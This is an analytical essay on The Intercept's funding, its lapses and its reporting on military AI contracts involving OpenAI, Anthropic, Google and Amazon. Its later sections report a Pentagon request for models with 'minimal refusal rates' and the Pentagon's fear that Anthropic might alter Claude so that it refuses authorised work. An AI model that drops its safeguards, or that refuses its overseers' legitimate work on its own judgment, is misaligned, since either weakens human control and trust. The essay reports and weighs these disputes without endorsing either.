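# The Intercept's reporting on military AI, surveillance and technology companies

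## The outlet, its money and how its technology reporting works

The Intercept is an American nonprofit news outlet that publishes investigations, political reporting, commentary and podcasts online. Glenn Greenwald, Laura Poitras and Jeremy Scahill launched it on 10 February 2014. The year before, Greenwald and Poitras had broken the story of Edward Snowden, the contractor who copied secret surveillance files from the National Security Agency (NSA), and the site's purpose at first was to continue reporting from those files. Its publisher was First Look Media, which eBay founder Pierre Omidyar had set up in 2013 with a pledge of $250 million.

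The early stories were about spy agencies. A 2014 story described ICREACH, an NSA search engine that gave 23 US government agencies access to hundreds of millions of records on Americans and foreigners. A 2015 story described a programme by the British agency GCHQ to record what every internet user searched for and read. First Look closed the Snowden archive in 2019 and laid off its research team, saying its editorial priorities had changed. All three founders have since left. Greenwald resigned in October 2020, accusing his editors of censoring an article about Joe Biden; they replied that they had asked him for evidence. First Look dropped Poitras a month later, in a dispute that goes back to the Reality Winner case described below. Scahill left in 2024 to start another site, Drop Site News, with Ryan Grim, the outlet's Washington bureau chief.

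### Money

Omidyar largely funded The Intercept for its first nine years. First Look's nonprofit arm budgeted $26 million in each of 2017 and 2018, much of it for The Intercept. In late 2022 Omidyar decided to stop funding it, and in January 2023 the outlet became an independent nonprofit. According to Axios' *The Intercept spinning off as an independent nonprofit* (2023), its former parent promised a multiyear grant to help with the transition, and the outlet cut an unstated number of jobs.

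Tani (2024) later reported in *The Intercept is running out of cash*, an article for the news site Semafor, that First Look had initially offered $12 million, about half of what The Intercept's leaders wanted. Roger Hodge, the editor-in-chief, told the board that this was too little and that it should close the outlet and spend the money on severance. Annie Chabel, a consultant who became chief executive, helped get the offer raised to $14 million and presented a plan to fund the outlet through small donors and large philanthropic gifts.

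The Intercept lost most of a large gift when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had awarded the outlet $3.25 million for reporting on pandemic prevention and biosafety, but only $500,000 had arrived.

In February 2024 The Intercept laid off 16 people, about a third of its newsroom, and the board fired Hodge, who had told Chabel he would make no more cuts. Internal projections from March, which Tani obtained, showed the outlet losing roughly $300,000 a month, with less than $1 million left by November and nothing by May 2025. Chabel called this a worst case. Scahill and Grim asked the board to resign and hand them the site, but the board declined. By June, staff were asking the board to dismiss Chabel, according to Semafor's *Money woes, staff issues strain the Intercept*.

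The Intercept avoided the worst case. The latest full-year figures in public databases of tax filings are for 2024. Impala's *The Intercept Media Inc* lists revenue of $5,597,043 and expenses of $9,519,616, a loss of about $327,000 a month, which is close to the leaked estimate. Siviq, another such database, puts net assets at $3.85 million at the end of the year, down from $7.77 million but well above the projected floor. Contributions fell by 71 percent between 2023 and 2024, probably because of a one-time grant rather than a loss of donors. The 2023 total of $18.7 million very likely includes the $14 million parting grant. Without it, contributions that year were about $4.7 million, a little less than the $5.4 million of 2024.

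At the 2024 rate of loss, The Intercept's remaining assets would have lasted about another year. It was still publishing in autumn 2026, so it must have raised more money or spent less since then. Its *About* page lists a small staff of 24, including eight reporters, and only one person has technology in his title.

### Politics

AllSides, an American company that rates the political lean of news outlets, puts The Intercept in its "Left" category. A panel of one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning reviewer confirmed the rating in October 2023. They found mainly an "anti-elite bias from the left perspective", with criticism of the Biden administration, large corporations and Israel. The outlet does not claim to be neutral, and the mission statement on its *About* page reads, "We're here to change the world, not just describe it." In its *Mid-Year Impact Report 2026*, written for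 its supporters, The Intercept describes itself as "documenting the truth of the war on Gaza" while mainstream outlets looked away.

Chabel says that coverage has lost The Intercept funding. She told Froio (2025), in *Lost funding and crackdowns on criticisms of Israel*, an article for the nonprofit news site Prism, that specific funders had called The Intercept "biased on Israel-Palestine" and that others who seemed sympathetic stopped answering emails once the war began. She would not name them. She answered the charge of bias by saying that most other outlets follow the Israeli line and that The Intercept covers what they leave out. She also said small donors had stepped in and were paying for about 60 percent of the budget. Tani explains the lack of large donations differently: The Intercept made its name partly by investigating rich liberals who back moderate Democrats, and many of the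 same people run philanthropy. Chabel has an obvious interest in her own explanation, but both could be true.

The Intercept's politics matter most to its technology reporting in the case of Project Nimbus, under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to the Israeli state. An outlet's politics shape which contracts its reporters look for, whom they ask for comment and how its headlines read. Because those politics don't affect the wording of a contract, the documents are worth reading separately from the articles based on them.

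### The technology desk

Sam Biddle joined The Intercept in June 2016 from Gawker, the gossip and news site. Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded the data company Palantir, had secretly paid for lawsuits against Gawker's owner, which filed for bankruptcy that month. When The Intercept announced Biddle's appointment, it wrote that Silicon Valley had not had enough "adversarial coverage". It described Thiel's campaign as an extreme example of how technology companies had come to feel entitled to a certain kind of press.

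The outlet planned to treat technology companies as it had treated the NSA, as powerful institutions whose conduct needs watching, and to ask in particular how their products erode privacy. It also needed lawyers to defend it against the reaction. In announcing the new beat, the outlet said Omidyar's backing would let reporters take on any industry without fear of being sued out of existence. It responded to the point that Omidyar was himself a technology billionaire by saying it had full editorial independence.

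Biddle, now senior technology reporter, says he covers privacy threats, surveillance, defence "and other unpleasant topics". His earlier stories dealt with Palantir's work for Western spy agencies and Facebook's secret rules for removing posts. He is the desk's main reporter, but others contribute. He wrote four of the ten newest stories on The Intercept's *Technology* page at the end of September 2026. Nikita Mazurov and Matt Sledge had covered Flock, which makes surveillance cameras that read number plates, and the columnist Natasha Lennard had argued that talk of an AI apocalypse distracts from harms already under way. Micah Lee, a security specialist who also reported, lost his job in the 2024 cuts. Biddle also reports on OpenAI, which The Intercept sued in February 2024 over the use of its articles to train ChatGPT.

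A few technical terms recur in this work. A large language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text that answers requests in words or code; ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Developers train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help with building a weapon, and a model's refusal rate is the share of requests it refuses. Cloud computing means renting storage and processing power in somebody else's data centres. The company that rents them out often has only a limited view of how customers use them.

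### What the documents can prove

The Intercept (2017) described its methods to readers as mostly old-fashioned: cultivating sources, knocking on doors, reading court records, filing requests under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) and, increasingly, receiving material from whistleblowers. Its stories about military AI rely heavily on documents, mostly of four kinds.

The easiest evidence to get is text that a company has published itself. A reporter can use dated copies of a web page to prove that a sentence was there one day and gone the next, and any reader can repeat the check in a public web archive. The comparison does not show why the company made the change, or what any particular customer was doing before or after it.

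How much such a change matters depends on the legal force of the text. A company writes its usage policy alone and can rewrite it alone. If a customer breaks the policy, the company may cut off the service or do nothing, and outsiders generally cannot make it act. Standard terms of service become a contract when the customer accepts them. They usually require the customer to follow the usage policy, but the company still drafts them and normally keeps the right to revise them. An executed contract is the final agreement that both sides have signed, and ordinarily neither can change it without the other's consent. Large customers, especially governments, negotiate such contracts, under which the negotiated terms commonly override the standard ones if the two conflict. A company can therefore truthfully publish a ban on some use while one customer holds a contract under which the ban does not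 apply, so anyone who wants to know what an army may do with a product has to see the signed contract.

Reporters seldom get that far, and the closest they come is often a tender document, in which a government sets out what it wants to buy and on what terms. A tender is good evidence of what the buyer asked for. If it made certain terms a condition of bidding, it is also fair evidence that the winner accepted them, though the parties may have changed the text before signing. It doesn't show what the supplier later delivered.

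Leaked files can reveal information that no company or agency would publish, such as internal warnings, legal advice and what managers privately expected a customer to do. But the leaker chooses what to pass on, and a memo raising concerns may have had a reassuring reply that nobody leaked. Reporters also have to establish that a file is genuine. The surest way is to show it to the institution it came from, but this can allow the institution to identify the source.

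Records released under FOIA come from the agency itself, so their authenticity is not in question. They can include signed contracts, which makes them the strongest evidence of what the US government and a company agreed. But they are slow to get, and an agency may ignore a request until it is sued. The Intercept had to sue for the Pentagon's agreements with AI companies that it reported on in September 2026. Agencies can also black out classified material and trade secrets, which are often the passages that matter. A file may mix drafts and proposals with signed agreements, so a reporter has to say which is which. FOIA covers only US federal agencies, not Google or the Israeli defence ministry, so reporting on Project Nimbus has to rely on other kinds of evidence. Even a complete contract shows only what the parties were allowed or required to do. Reporters need logs, witnesses and investigations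 to establish how soldiers used the software.

### Fabricated quotes and an exposed source

The Intercept has had two serious failures of its own, the first involving dishonesty and the second carelessness. In *A Note to Readers* (2016), editor-in-chief Betsy Reed disclosed that Juan Thompson, a staff reporter from November 2014 until January 2016, had invented quotes and set up fake email accounts, including one in Reed's name. In three instances, the people quoted said nobody had interviewed them. Other quotes were attributed to people the outlet could not trace or who did not remember Thompson. Reed apologised, retracted one story and corrected four. The outlet left all five online with labels and alerted other newsrooms that had repeated them. Thompson admitted to the fake accounts but stood by his published work and did not cooperate with the review. In an email published by Gawker,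 he said he had used pseudonyms to protect poor black people who did not want their names in print.

Thompson wrote mostly short pieces on news events and criminal justice, and his deception depended on quotes that editors could not check. It would be much harder to fake a contract when a government agency holds the original.

In the second case the document was genuine, and its source was arrested. On 5 June 2017 The Intercept published a top-secret NSA report on attempts by Russian military intelligence to hack into US voting systems. An anonymous sender had mailed it to the outlet. NPR reported that an Intercept reporter, to check that it was real, shared a photograph of the printout with a government contractor he trusted, and that the contractor told his bosses, who informed the FBI. According to the FBI's *Affidavit in support of arrest of Reality Leigh Winner* (2017), the NSA noticed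 that the pages of the copy it received from the outlet looked folded or creased, as if somebody had printed them and carried them out of a secure building. It checked its records and found that six people had printed the report. Of the six, only Reality Winner, a 25-year-old contract employee in Georgia, had a work computer that showed email contact with The Intercept.

The government announced Winner's arrest on the day of publication. She pleaded guilty under the Espionage Act and in August 2018 was sentenced to five years and three months, which prosecutors called the longest sentence ever in a federal court for leaking to the media. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker dates her release to 14 June 2021. The print log had only six names, so the NSA might well have found Winner anyway once the story appeared, but the outlet's handling of the document gave the agency a clue and let it start looking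 sooner.

An internal review followed. In The Intercept's *First Look to Support Defense of Reality Winner in Espionage Act Prosecution* (2017), Reed wrote that "at several points in the editorial process" the outlet had fallen short of its own standards, and took responsibility. Reed promised security training for all staff, regular involvement of the security team in editing, and better guidance for whistleblowers. A First Look fund paid for a second law firm for Winner and put up $50,000 to match public donations to a support campaign.

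Critics thought this was too little. In September 2020 Ben Smith of the New York Times wrote that "The Intercept didn't seem to try to protect its source", in a column excerpted in Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading* (2020). The Intercept (2020) replied that the column contained little new, that it had admitted its errors three years earlier, and that a top-secret document sent anonymously by post had been hard to handle. Poitras, who had publicly criticised the outlet for holding nobody to account, lost her position that November. In *Open Letter*, Poitras (2021) called her removal retaliation. First Look said it had not renewed her contract because she was no longer active in the company.

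Biddle was one of four reporters on the byline of the NSA story, though public criticism of how the outlet handled the document focused on a colleague. His own beat depends on people inside companies and agencies taking the same risk Winner took, and the channel they use to contact the outlet remains vulnerable. Freedom of the Press Foundation, which campaigns to protect journalists and their sources, has since reported that an impostor took over a Signal username that The Intercept had once listed on its tips page and posed as the outlet.

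## OpenAI and the Pentagon, from a deleted rule to contract files

The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* reported on 12 January 2024 that OpenAI had dropped the words "military and warfare" from its usage policy two days earlier. The article based this on the old and new text of a public web page. The table gives both wordings and shows how each applies to three possible military uses of ChatGPT.

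| | Before 10 January 2024 | From 10 January 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | No "activity that has high risk of physical harm" | Don't "use our service to harm yourself or others" |
| Examples | "weapons development", "military and warfare" | "develop or use weapons" |
| Processing army purchase orders | Banned on a broad reading, allowed on a narrow one | Allowed |
| Analysing intelligence | Banned on a broad reading, unclear on a narrow one | Unclear |
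| Designing a weapon | Banned | Banned |

OpenAI rewrote the whole page that day. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) describes the new version as "clearer" and mentions more guidance for particular services, but it does not mention the military, so "quietly" is a fair description. OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix told The Intercept that the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember, such as "Don't harm others", but would not say whether that principle ruled out all military use. In a second email, which The Intercept added to the story on 16 January, Felix said OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work and was planning cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Felix wrote that the goal of the update was "to provide clarity and the ability to have these discussions".

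Intelligence analysis is the hard case under the new policy because many uses fall between the harmless and the forbidden. Having ChatGPT summarise foreign newspapers harms nobody, but using it to choose a house for an air strike arguably does. In a statement printed in The Intercept's *Microsoft Pitched OpenAI’s DALL-E as Battlefield Tool for U.S. Military* (2024), Felix said the policy also forbade "communications surveillance", which would rule out sifting through tapped phone calls.

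The Intercept called the old rule a "blanket ban", which is a reasonable reading, though the policy had no separate rule against military use. An unofficial copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2023) lists 14 kinds of forbidden use. One is "activity that has high risk of physical harm", with "military and warfare" as an example. A rule against "dangerous sports, including climbing" would normally cover all climbing, and OpenAI's rule can be read the same way. OpenAI could still have argued that an order for boots carries no such risk and so was never forbidden, but Felix's second email suggests that the company itself saw the old wording as an obstacle, or at least as a source of doubt. It is unknown how OpenAI would have enforced the rule. When The Intercept asked in 2023, the company would not say whether it would hold the Pentagon to the ban.

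### Microsoft's sales pitch

The military could get around the ban by buying OpenAI's technology from another company. Microsoft had invested billions in OpenAI and resold its tools. In April 2024 The Intercept reported on a presentation Microsoft gave in October 2023, when the old policy still applied, at an AI training seminar hosted by the US Space Force in Los Angeles. One bullet point suggested "using the DALL-E models to create images to train battle management systems". DALL-E is OpenAI's image generator, and a battle management system is software that commanders use to follow a fight and direct troops and fire. The idea was presumably to show military software many artificial pictures, of tank columns for instance, so that it would recognise real ones.

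The journalist Jack Poulson found the slides on the public website of Alethia Labs, a consultancy that works with the Pentagon. Microsoft confirmed the pitch but said the Pentagon had not begun using DALL-E this way. It called the use "potential", although the slide listed it among "common" uses. OpenAI said it had played no part in the presentation and had sold the Pentagon nothing.

Microsoft said its own usage policies would apply if the Pentagon used an OpenAI tool through a Microsoft contract. OpenAI's ban therefore did not apply to customers who came through Microsoft. According to TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people*, several OpenAI employees have since disclosed that the Pentagon used OpenAI's models during the ban, when the Pentagon had a contract with Microsoft. Deleting the ban in January 2024 mattered more for what OpenAI could sell directly.

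### The prototype contracts of 2025

OpenAI got its first big direct contract in 2025, when the Pentagon made agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, to build prototypes of military AI tools. GovConWire's *OpenAI Books $200M DOD OTA for Frontier AI Prototyping Work* lists the uses OpenAI named publicly, including analysing purchasing data and defending against cyberattacks. The Pentagon's description was broader and covered "both warfighting and enterprise domains".

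The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, published in September 2026, dates all four deals to July 2025. For OpenAI, this is a month late. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a database entry for the contract, gives a start date of 16 June 2025 and reproduces a Pentagon announcement from the same month. The entry also shows that the $200 million is a ceiling, of which the Pentagon committed only $1,999,998 at the start, about one percent. The amount committed was still $2.0 million when the entry last changed, in March 2026, though the end date had moved from June 2026 to June 2027.

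The public can see little more than this without going to court. The four deals are "other transaction agreements", contracts outside the normal federal purchasing rules. Poulson explains in *OpenAI contract with US Cyber Command* that this exempts them from disclosure on USASpending.gov, the government's public spending site.

### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic's Claude was at first the only AI model available on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to a New York Times report that Currier (2026) quotes in *Pentagon Makes Deals With A.I. Companies to Expand Classified Work*. Anthropic and the Pentagon began to quarrel in autumn 2025, during talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, an internal platform. Anthropic's terms barred customers from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or to build autonomous weapons. The Pentagon asked the company to permit "all lawful uses" instead,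 according to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Pentagon can’t ban Anthropic’s AI models* (2026).

The two positions differ because some of what Anthropic feared is legal. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told Fortune that US agencies can legally buy Americans' data from brokers (*OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance*, 2026). An agency that buys enough of this data and analyses it with AI may conduct mass surveillance without breaking any law. Anthropic wanted the contract itself to forbid this.

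The talks failed at the end of February 2026. President Trump ordered the government to phase out Anthropic's products within six months, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label that bars its products from Pentagon work, including work by contractors. Parloff (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, calls the designation unprecedented.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended one designation in March and ruled for the company on 27 August. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers but found that it had broken the law by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. She saw no "articulable basis" for believing that the company would sabotage its own model, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal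 and baseless'*.

A month later, on 25 September, the appeals court in Washington came close to the opposite view and upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude so it would not do work the Pentagon considered authorised, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would take the case. The Intercept's September stories mention that a judge had overturned "the designation" but omit the second one.

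### OpenAI's agreement of 27 February

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks on the night Anthropic said it would sue. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Pentagon had accepted limits on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. According to Axios' *OpenAI reaches agreement with Pentagon to use AI models*, a person familiar with the deal said its restrictions reflected existing law and Pentagon policy and did not set new standards.

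The next day OpenAI published parts of the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which named three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. The published contract text, however, allows the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes". In March The Intercept argued in *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* that this left the public to take Altman, Trump and Hegseth at their word.

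OpenAI strengthened the text on surveillance within days. The 2 March version includes a promise that nobody will "intentionally" use the system for domestic spying on Americans. It also records the Pentagon's understanding that this forbids "deliberate" tracking with commercially bought data. The Intercept objected to "intentionally" and "deliberate" because US agencies have long maintained that they may lawfully pick up Americans' communications while spying on foreigners. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, added that the Pentagon might not consider it "surveillance" to build dossiers on citizens from databases. These gaps are serious, but a ban on tracking Americans with bought data still goes further than current law, if the signed contract contains it and the Pentagon reads it as an ordinary person would.

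The Intercept also found a clear error in a statement by Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security, who had written on X that the Pentagon has "no legal authority" to collect or analyse commercial data at scale. A declassified intelligence report from 2022 describes Pentagon agencies doing so, and the Defense Intelligence Agency had bought Americans' location data without warrants.

The clause on weapons is looser. It forbids the system to direct autonomous weapons independently only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", and the Pentagon writes its own policy. OpenAI says the contract holds the Pentagon to today's laws and policies even if they change later. But the published passage gives a date for only one Pentagon directive, and nothing in it says that the current versions of the other rules will continue to apply. OpenAI's technical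 argument is stronger. It says its models run only in the cloud, while a fully autonomous weapon would need one on board. A model on a distant server can still help pick targets, however. The Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command had used Anthropic's models for "target identification" in the bombing of Iran.

OpenAI says it can enforce all this because it controls the safety software around its models, has its own cleared staff involved and could end the contract if the Pentagon broke it. Altman reportedly told employees that Hegseth would have the final say over how the Pentagon used the technology. When The Intercept asked for the contract language, the company sent links to Altman's earlier statements.

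The March article is partly an attack on the characters of Altman, Trump and Hegseth, but its close reading of the clauses is more valuable. Carson, the article's main named critic of the wording, co-founded a political fundraising group that gets some of its money from Anthropic. The Intercept added this on 12 March, after publication.

### More than 400 pages

The Intercept got a large part of the paperwork by suing for it under FOIA with Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit that the commercial litigator Tyler Whitmer founded in 2024. LASST works mainly through US courts to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI and biotechnology. It also runs a fund that pays legal costs for AI whistleblowers, according to AIWI's *LASST*, a guide for whistleblowers. The group therefore has its own agenda on AI, but the more than 400 pages came from the Pentagon.

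The files cover the 2025 agreements with all four companies and later amendments. In The Intercept's account, the companies and the military agreed to share a great deal of information. The companies would brief officials on how well their models performed and where the technology was heading, comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy and join its staff in simulated crises. In return, they could receive test data, plans for adopting AI and briefings on military missions and threats. Google would also brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use AI. The stated aim was to refine the models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and "autonomous systems", a term that includes weapons and many other systems.

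The companies also agreed to forecast the risks of their own future models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, called this a conflict of interest. She is right, but the developers know things about their unreleased models that outsiders don't. The Pentagon could ask the companies for forecasts and also pay an independent reviewer to check them.

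An amendment dated 27 February, the date OpenAI gave publicly, provides for company engineers to work inside the military. OpenAI announced this in its post the next day, but the files add that the engineers may work in "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands that run US operations around the world.

The Pentagon redacted descriptions of products it had added to the contracts, citing military secrecy and business confidentiality. It also redacted an entire section of OpenAI's amendment called "System Oversight". The Intercept notes that the files on Google and xAI have no such section, but the government had not yet handed over those companies' agreements for classified networks, which could include one.

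### "Minimal refusal rates"

One phrase in the files led to a dispute that remains unsettled. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reported on an updated version of OpenAI's prototype contract, labelled P00003. Under this version, OpenAI was to deliver, among other things, tested and refined "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models that are "designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the government signed a separate document on 6 February 2026 recording their agreement to an expanded P00003.

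The Intercept had asked only for executed contracts, and none of the released files was labeled a draft. When it asked whether this one was final, the Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon said it was the signed version. The Intercept then contacted OpenAI. Within hours, the lawyer told the outlet to disregard that answer because the Pentagon needed time to look into the matter.

Then a Pentagon official, Trevor Tiedeman, called to suggest that the document might be a draft. He did not know exactly what it was or why the Pentagon had released it. He promised a full explanation but then stopped replying. Some days later the lawyer wrote that the document "was not the final version" and that the correct one would follow, but gave no date. The correct version does not appear to have been released since.

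OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said that the Pentagon had proposed the language, OpenAI had rejected it, and the signed contract did not include it. The Pentagon said, more narrowly, that the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". That would also be true if OpenAI had signed the phrase on 6 February and a later amendment had replaced it.

So both sides agree that the Pentagon asked for such models, but it is unclear whether OpenAI ever accepted. The signature of 6 February doesn't prove that it did, since the two sides may have signed a version of P00003 with different wording. The amendment of 27 February has a section under the same heading, but the Pentagon blacked out all of its text. The lawyer's first answer is some evidence that OpenAI accepted, though a lawyer could easily have relied on a mislabelled file. OpenAI would also be taking a large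 risk by lying about a contract that a court case may yet make public.

It is also unclear what the phrase would have meant in practice, because the released text does not specify which requests the Pentagon had in mind. Khlaaf took it to mean "little or no safeguards". A model trained for the public turns down many requests that are routine in an army, and the consumer version of ChatGPT refused when The Intercept asked for help ranking targets for drone strikes. A military version could answer more of these requests and still refuse others. OpenAI wrote in February that it was not supplying models with the "guardrails off" and would not remove key safeguards to improve performance on national security work.

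### The case for military use, and a lawsuit

The outside experts in the January 2024 and September 2026 stories are all critics. Khlaaf appears in both September stories and in the January and April 2024 ones. Lucy Suchman, who argued in 2024 that OpenAI could not separate "weapons" from the command systems around them, belongs to a group that campaigns for limits on military robots. Sarah Myers West runs the AI Now Institute. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher, said the contracts had engineers helping to build systems "for surveillance, targeting, and killing", which is stronger than the contract language the outlet quotes. The critics may still be right, but readers get the other side mostly from company spokespeople.

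OpenAI argues that the US military needs strong AI models because potential adversaries are building AI into their armed forces, and that the people defending a democracy should have the best tools. It also says AI companies and elected governments will have to work closely together for the technology to turn out well. Much military work is also ordinary office work. In the 2025 announcement of its government business, OpenAI says ChatGPT saved state employees in a Pennsylvania pilot about 105 minutes a day on routine tasks.

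The Pentagon objects to Anthropic on different grounds, arguing that a private company should not decide which lawful operations a military may carry out. Khlaaf, a critic of the Pentagon's position, made a similar point to The Intercept, saying that companies were gaining power over decisions in war that are the duty of states. By May 2026 the Pentagon had largely prevailed with the rest of the industry. Several other large companies had accepted "any lawful use", including Google, which had dropped its own pledge against such work in 2025.

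The Intercept sued OpenAI and Microsoft six weeks after the story on the usage policy. The suit alleges that OpenAI broke a US law by removing authors' names and copyright notices from articles when it prepared them to train ChatGPT. A judge dismissed the claims against Microsoft in November 2024 and let part of the case against OpenAI continue. The Intercept still described the case as ongoing in September 2026.

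The Intercept disclosed the suit in the DALL-E story, the March 2026 critique and both September stories. The suit gives the outlet a reason to show OpenAI in a bad light. Like the outlet's politics, this may influence the headlines and the choice of experts, but not the wording of the documents.

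## Google, Amazon and Project Nimbus

A staff revolt over Project Maven led Google to pledge not to build AI for weapons, a pledge it dropped in 2025. The Pentagon started Maven in 2017 to speed up its analysts' work by using software to label cars, buildings and people in drone footage. On 6 March 2018 the technology site Gizmodo revealed that Google was helping. The Intercept's *Google Is Quietly Providing AI Technology for Drone Strike Targeting Project* (2018) appeared the same day, credited Gizmodo and added details of the deal. Google's contract ran through ECS Federal, a staffing company in Virginia, which hid Google's part from the public. The military wanted the labelled images to help it choose bombing targets in the war against the Islamic State. A Google spokesperson told Bloomberg that the software only flagged images for human review and was "for non-offensive uses only". Both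 accounts can be true, because an analyst could use software that only flags lorries to find lorries to bomb.

Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told worried staff that the Maven contract was worth "only" $9 million. Company emails from September 2017, which The Intercept obtained for *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018), put Google's share at $15 million over 18 months. Aileen Black of the defence sales team wrote that as the programme grew, spending was "budgeted at 250 M per year". The Intercept took this to be Google's expected revenue, but it could also mean the budget for the whole programme, of which Google would get a part, as in the first deal. Either way, the sales team saw Maven as a way into much larger Pentagon cloud contracts. Fei-Fei Li, the cloud division's chief scientist, warned that the press would treat the deal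 as "red meat". Black thought the news would leak and wanted Google to announce it first, but the company did not.

About a dozen employees resigned and several thousand signed a petition. On 1 June 2018 Greene told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it ended in March 2019. Gizmodo was again the first to report this, and The Intercept (2018) added that Google had not promised to avoid other military AI work. Chief executive Sundar Pichai confirmed this within a week, when he published the company's AI principles. According to *Google rules out using artificial intelligence for weapons*, the principles barred using AI for weapons or to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people", but Pichai said work with the military would continue in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

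Google stopped supplying AI for Maven but did not leave the project completely. In an email that The Intercept (2019) obtained, Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, told staff that another company would take over and would run some of the work on ordinary Google cloud servers. What Google had built by then is still unclear. A year after the first reports, The Intercept (2019) wrote that the public knew "precious little" beyond the basic story.

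Google removed its bans on using AI for weapons and surveillance on 4 February 2025. SiliconANGLE's *Google quietly changes stance on using AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reported that Google instead promised "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms". The new text describes how Google will work and no longer names things it will not do. In *Responsible AI*, Google cited a global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that Pichai had attended President Trump's inauguration a few weeks earlier.

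### What Google offered Israel

Israel's finance ministry announced Project Nimbus in April 2021 as a cloud for "the government, the defense establishment and others". The military's involvement was public from the start, but the list of services was not. The Intercept's *Documents Reveal Advanced AI Tools Google Is Selling to Israel* gave the first detailed account in July 2022. Jack Poulson, who later found the DALL-E slides, had noticed in Israeli contract papers the address of a publicly accessible training website for Nimbus users.

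The slides and videos covered the full set of AI tools on Google's cloud, including software to detect faces, sort images, track objects and guess at emotions. Google limits Cloud Vision, a ready-made tool, to detecting that a picture contains a face, without identifying the person. AutoML, which customers use to train models on their own data, has no such limit built in. Customers can download these models and run them offline, where Google cannot see them. An Israeli agency with a large store of photographs would gain more from AutoML than from Cloud Vision.

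Google's staff also made large claims for the technology. When someone at an online seminar asked whether Nimbus could tell if a person was lying, an engineer answered, "In principle: Yes". A second presenter said it would take a great deal of data. Researchers have found no reliable way to detect lies from a voice or face. In Google's own demonstration, Cloud Vision was 64 percent confident that the entrance to a Sydney funfair was an amusement park and 83 percent confident that it was a place of worship.

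Most of this was teaching material that Google gives to cloud customers everywhere. It is good evidence of what Israeli agencies could buy, and a reference to training for the Ministry of Defense suggests the ministry was an expected user. The Intercept found nothing in it about actual projects, and Google did not respond.

### The arms makers

The next document was a 63-page Israeli government tender, first published in 2021 and last updated in October 2023. It sets out how public bodies are to buy cloud services under Nimbus. In May 2024 The Intercept's *Israeli Weapons Firms Required to Buy Cloud Services From Google and Amazon* reported that an appendix lists bodies that must use the two companies, including the Bank of Israel, the airports authority and two state-owned arms makers, Rafael Advanced Defense Systems and Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI). Rafael makes the Spike missile and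 the Spice kits that turn ordinary bombs into guided ones, and IAI makes the Heron drone. Israel has used all three in Gaza.

Organizations on the list do not have to buy cloud services, but any that want them must use Google or Amazon unless two government committees grant an exemption. The tender document does not specify what the arms makers would buy or from which of the two. Rafael had announced in June 2023 that it was moving some unclassified work to Amazon. The appendix showed only that arms makers were potential Google customers. Google repeated that Nimbus was not aimed at weapons work, and Amazon declined to comment.

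### Whose terms apply

For years, Google has defended Nimbus by claiming that its own rules bind the Israeli government and that the work is not military in any sense that should worry people. In December 2024, The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google's Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* compared both claims with Israeli documents.

| Google's public position | Israeli documents |
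|---|---|
| Ministries "agree to comply with our Terms of Service and Acceptable Use Policy" | Only the Adjusted Terms of Service "shall apply to the cloud services" |
| Nimbus is "not directed at highly sensitive, classified, or military workloads" involving arms or spying | The government "may make any use of any service" in the supplier's catalogue |

The tender document directly contradicts the first claim. According to the document, Israel "adjusted" the winners' service agreements, and the adjusted versions replace the originals. Google could reply that the adjusted terms are also, in a sense, its terms, but its spokesperson's statement to Wired and Time linked to the standard versions on Google's website. Walker made much the same claim to employees in October 2024.

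The second claim, about what Nimbus is "directed at", is harder to disprove because the tender language covers what Israel may do, and a contract can permit military work without being designed for it. A separate document on the Nimbus marketplace, where agencies get other companies' software through Google, goes further and excludes restrictions "of any kind", even "permitted use" rules. So if the military did bring sensitive work to the cloud, the tender papers gave Google no obvious ground to object.

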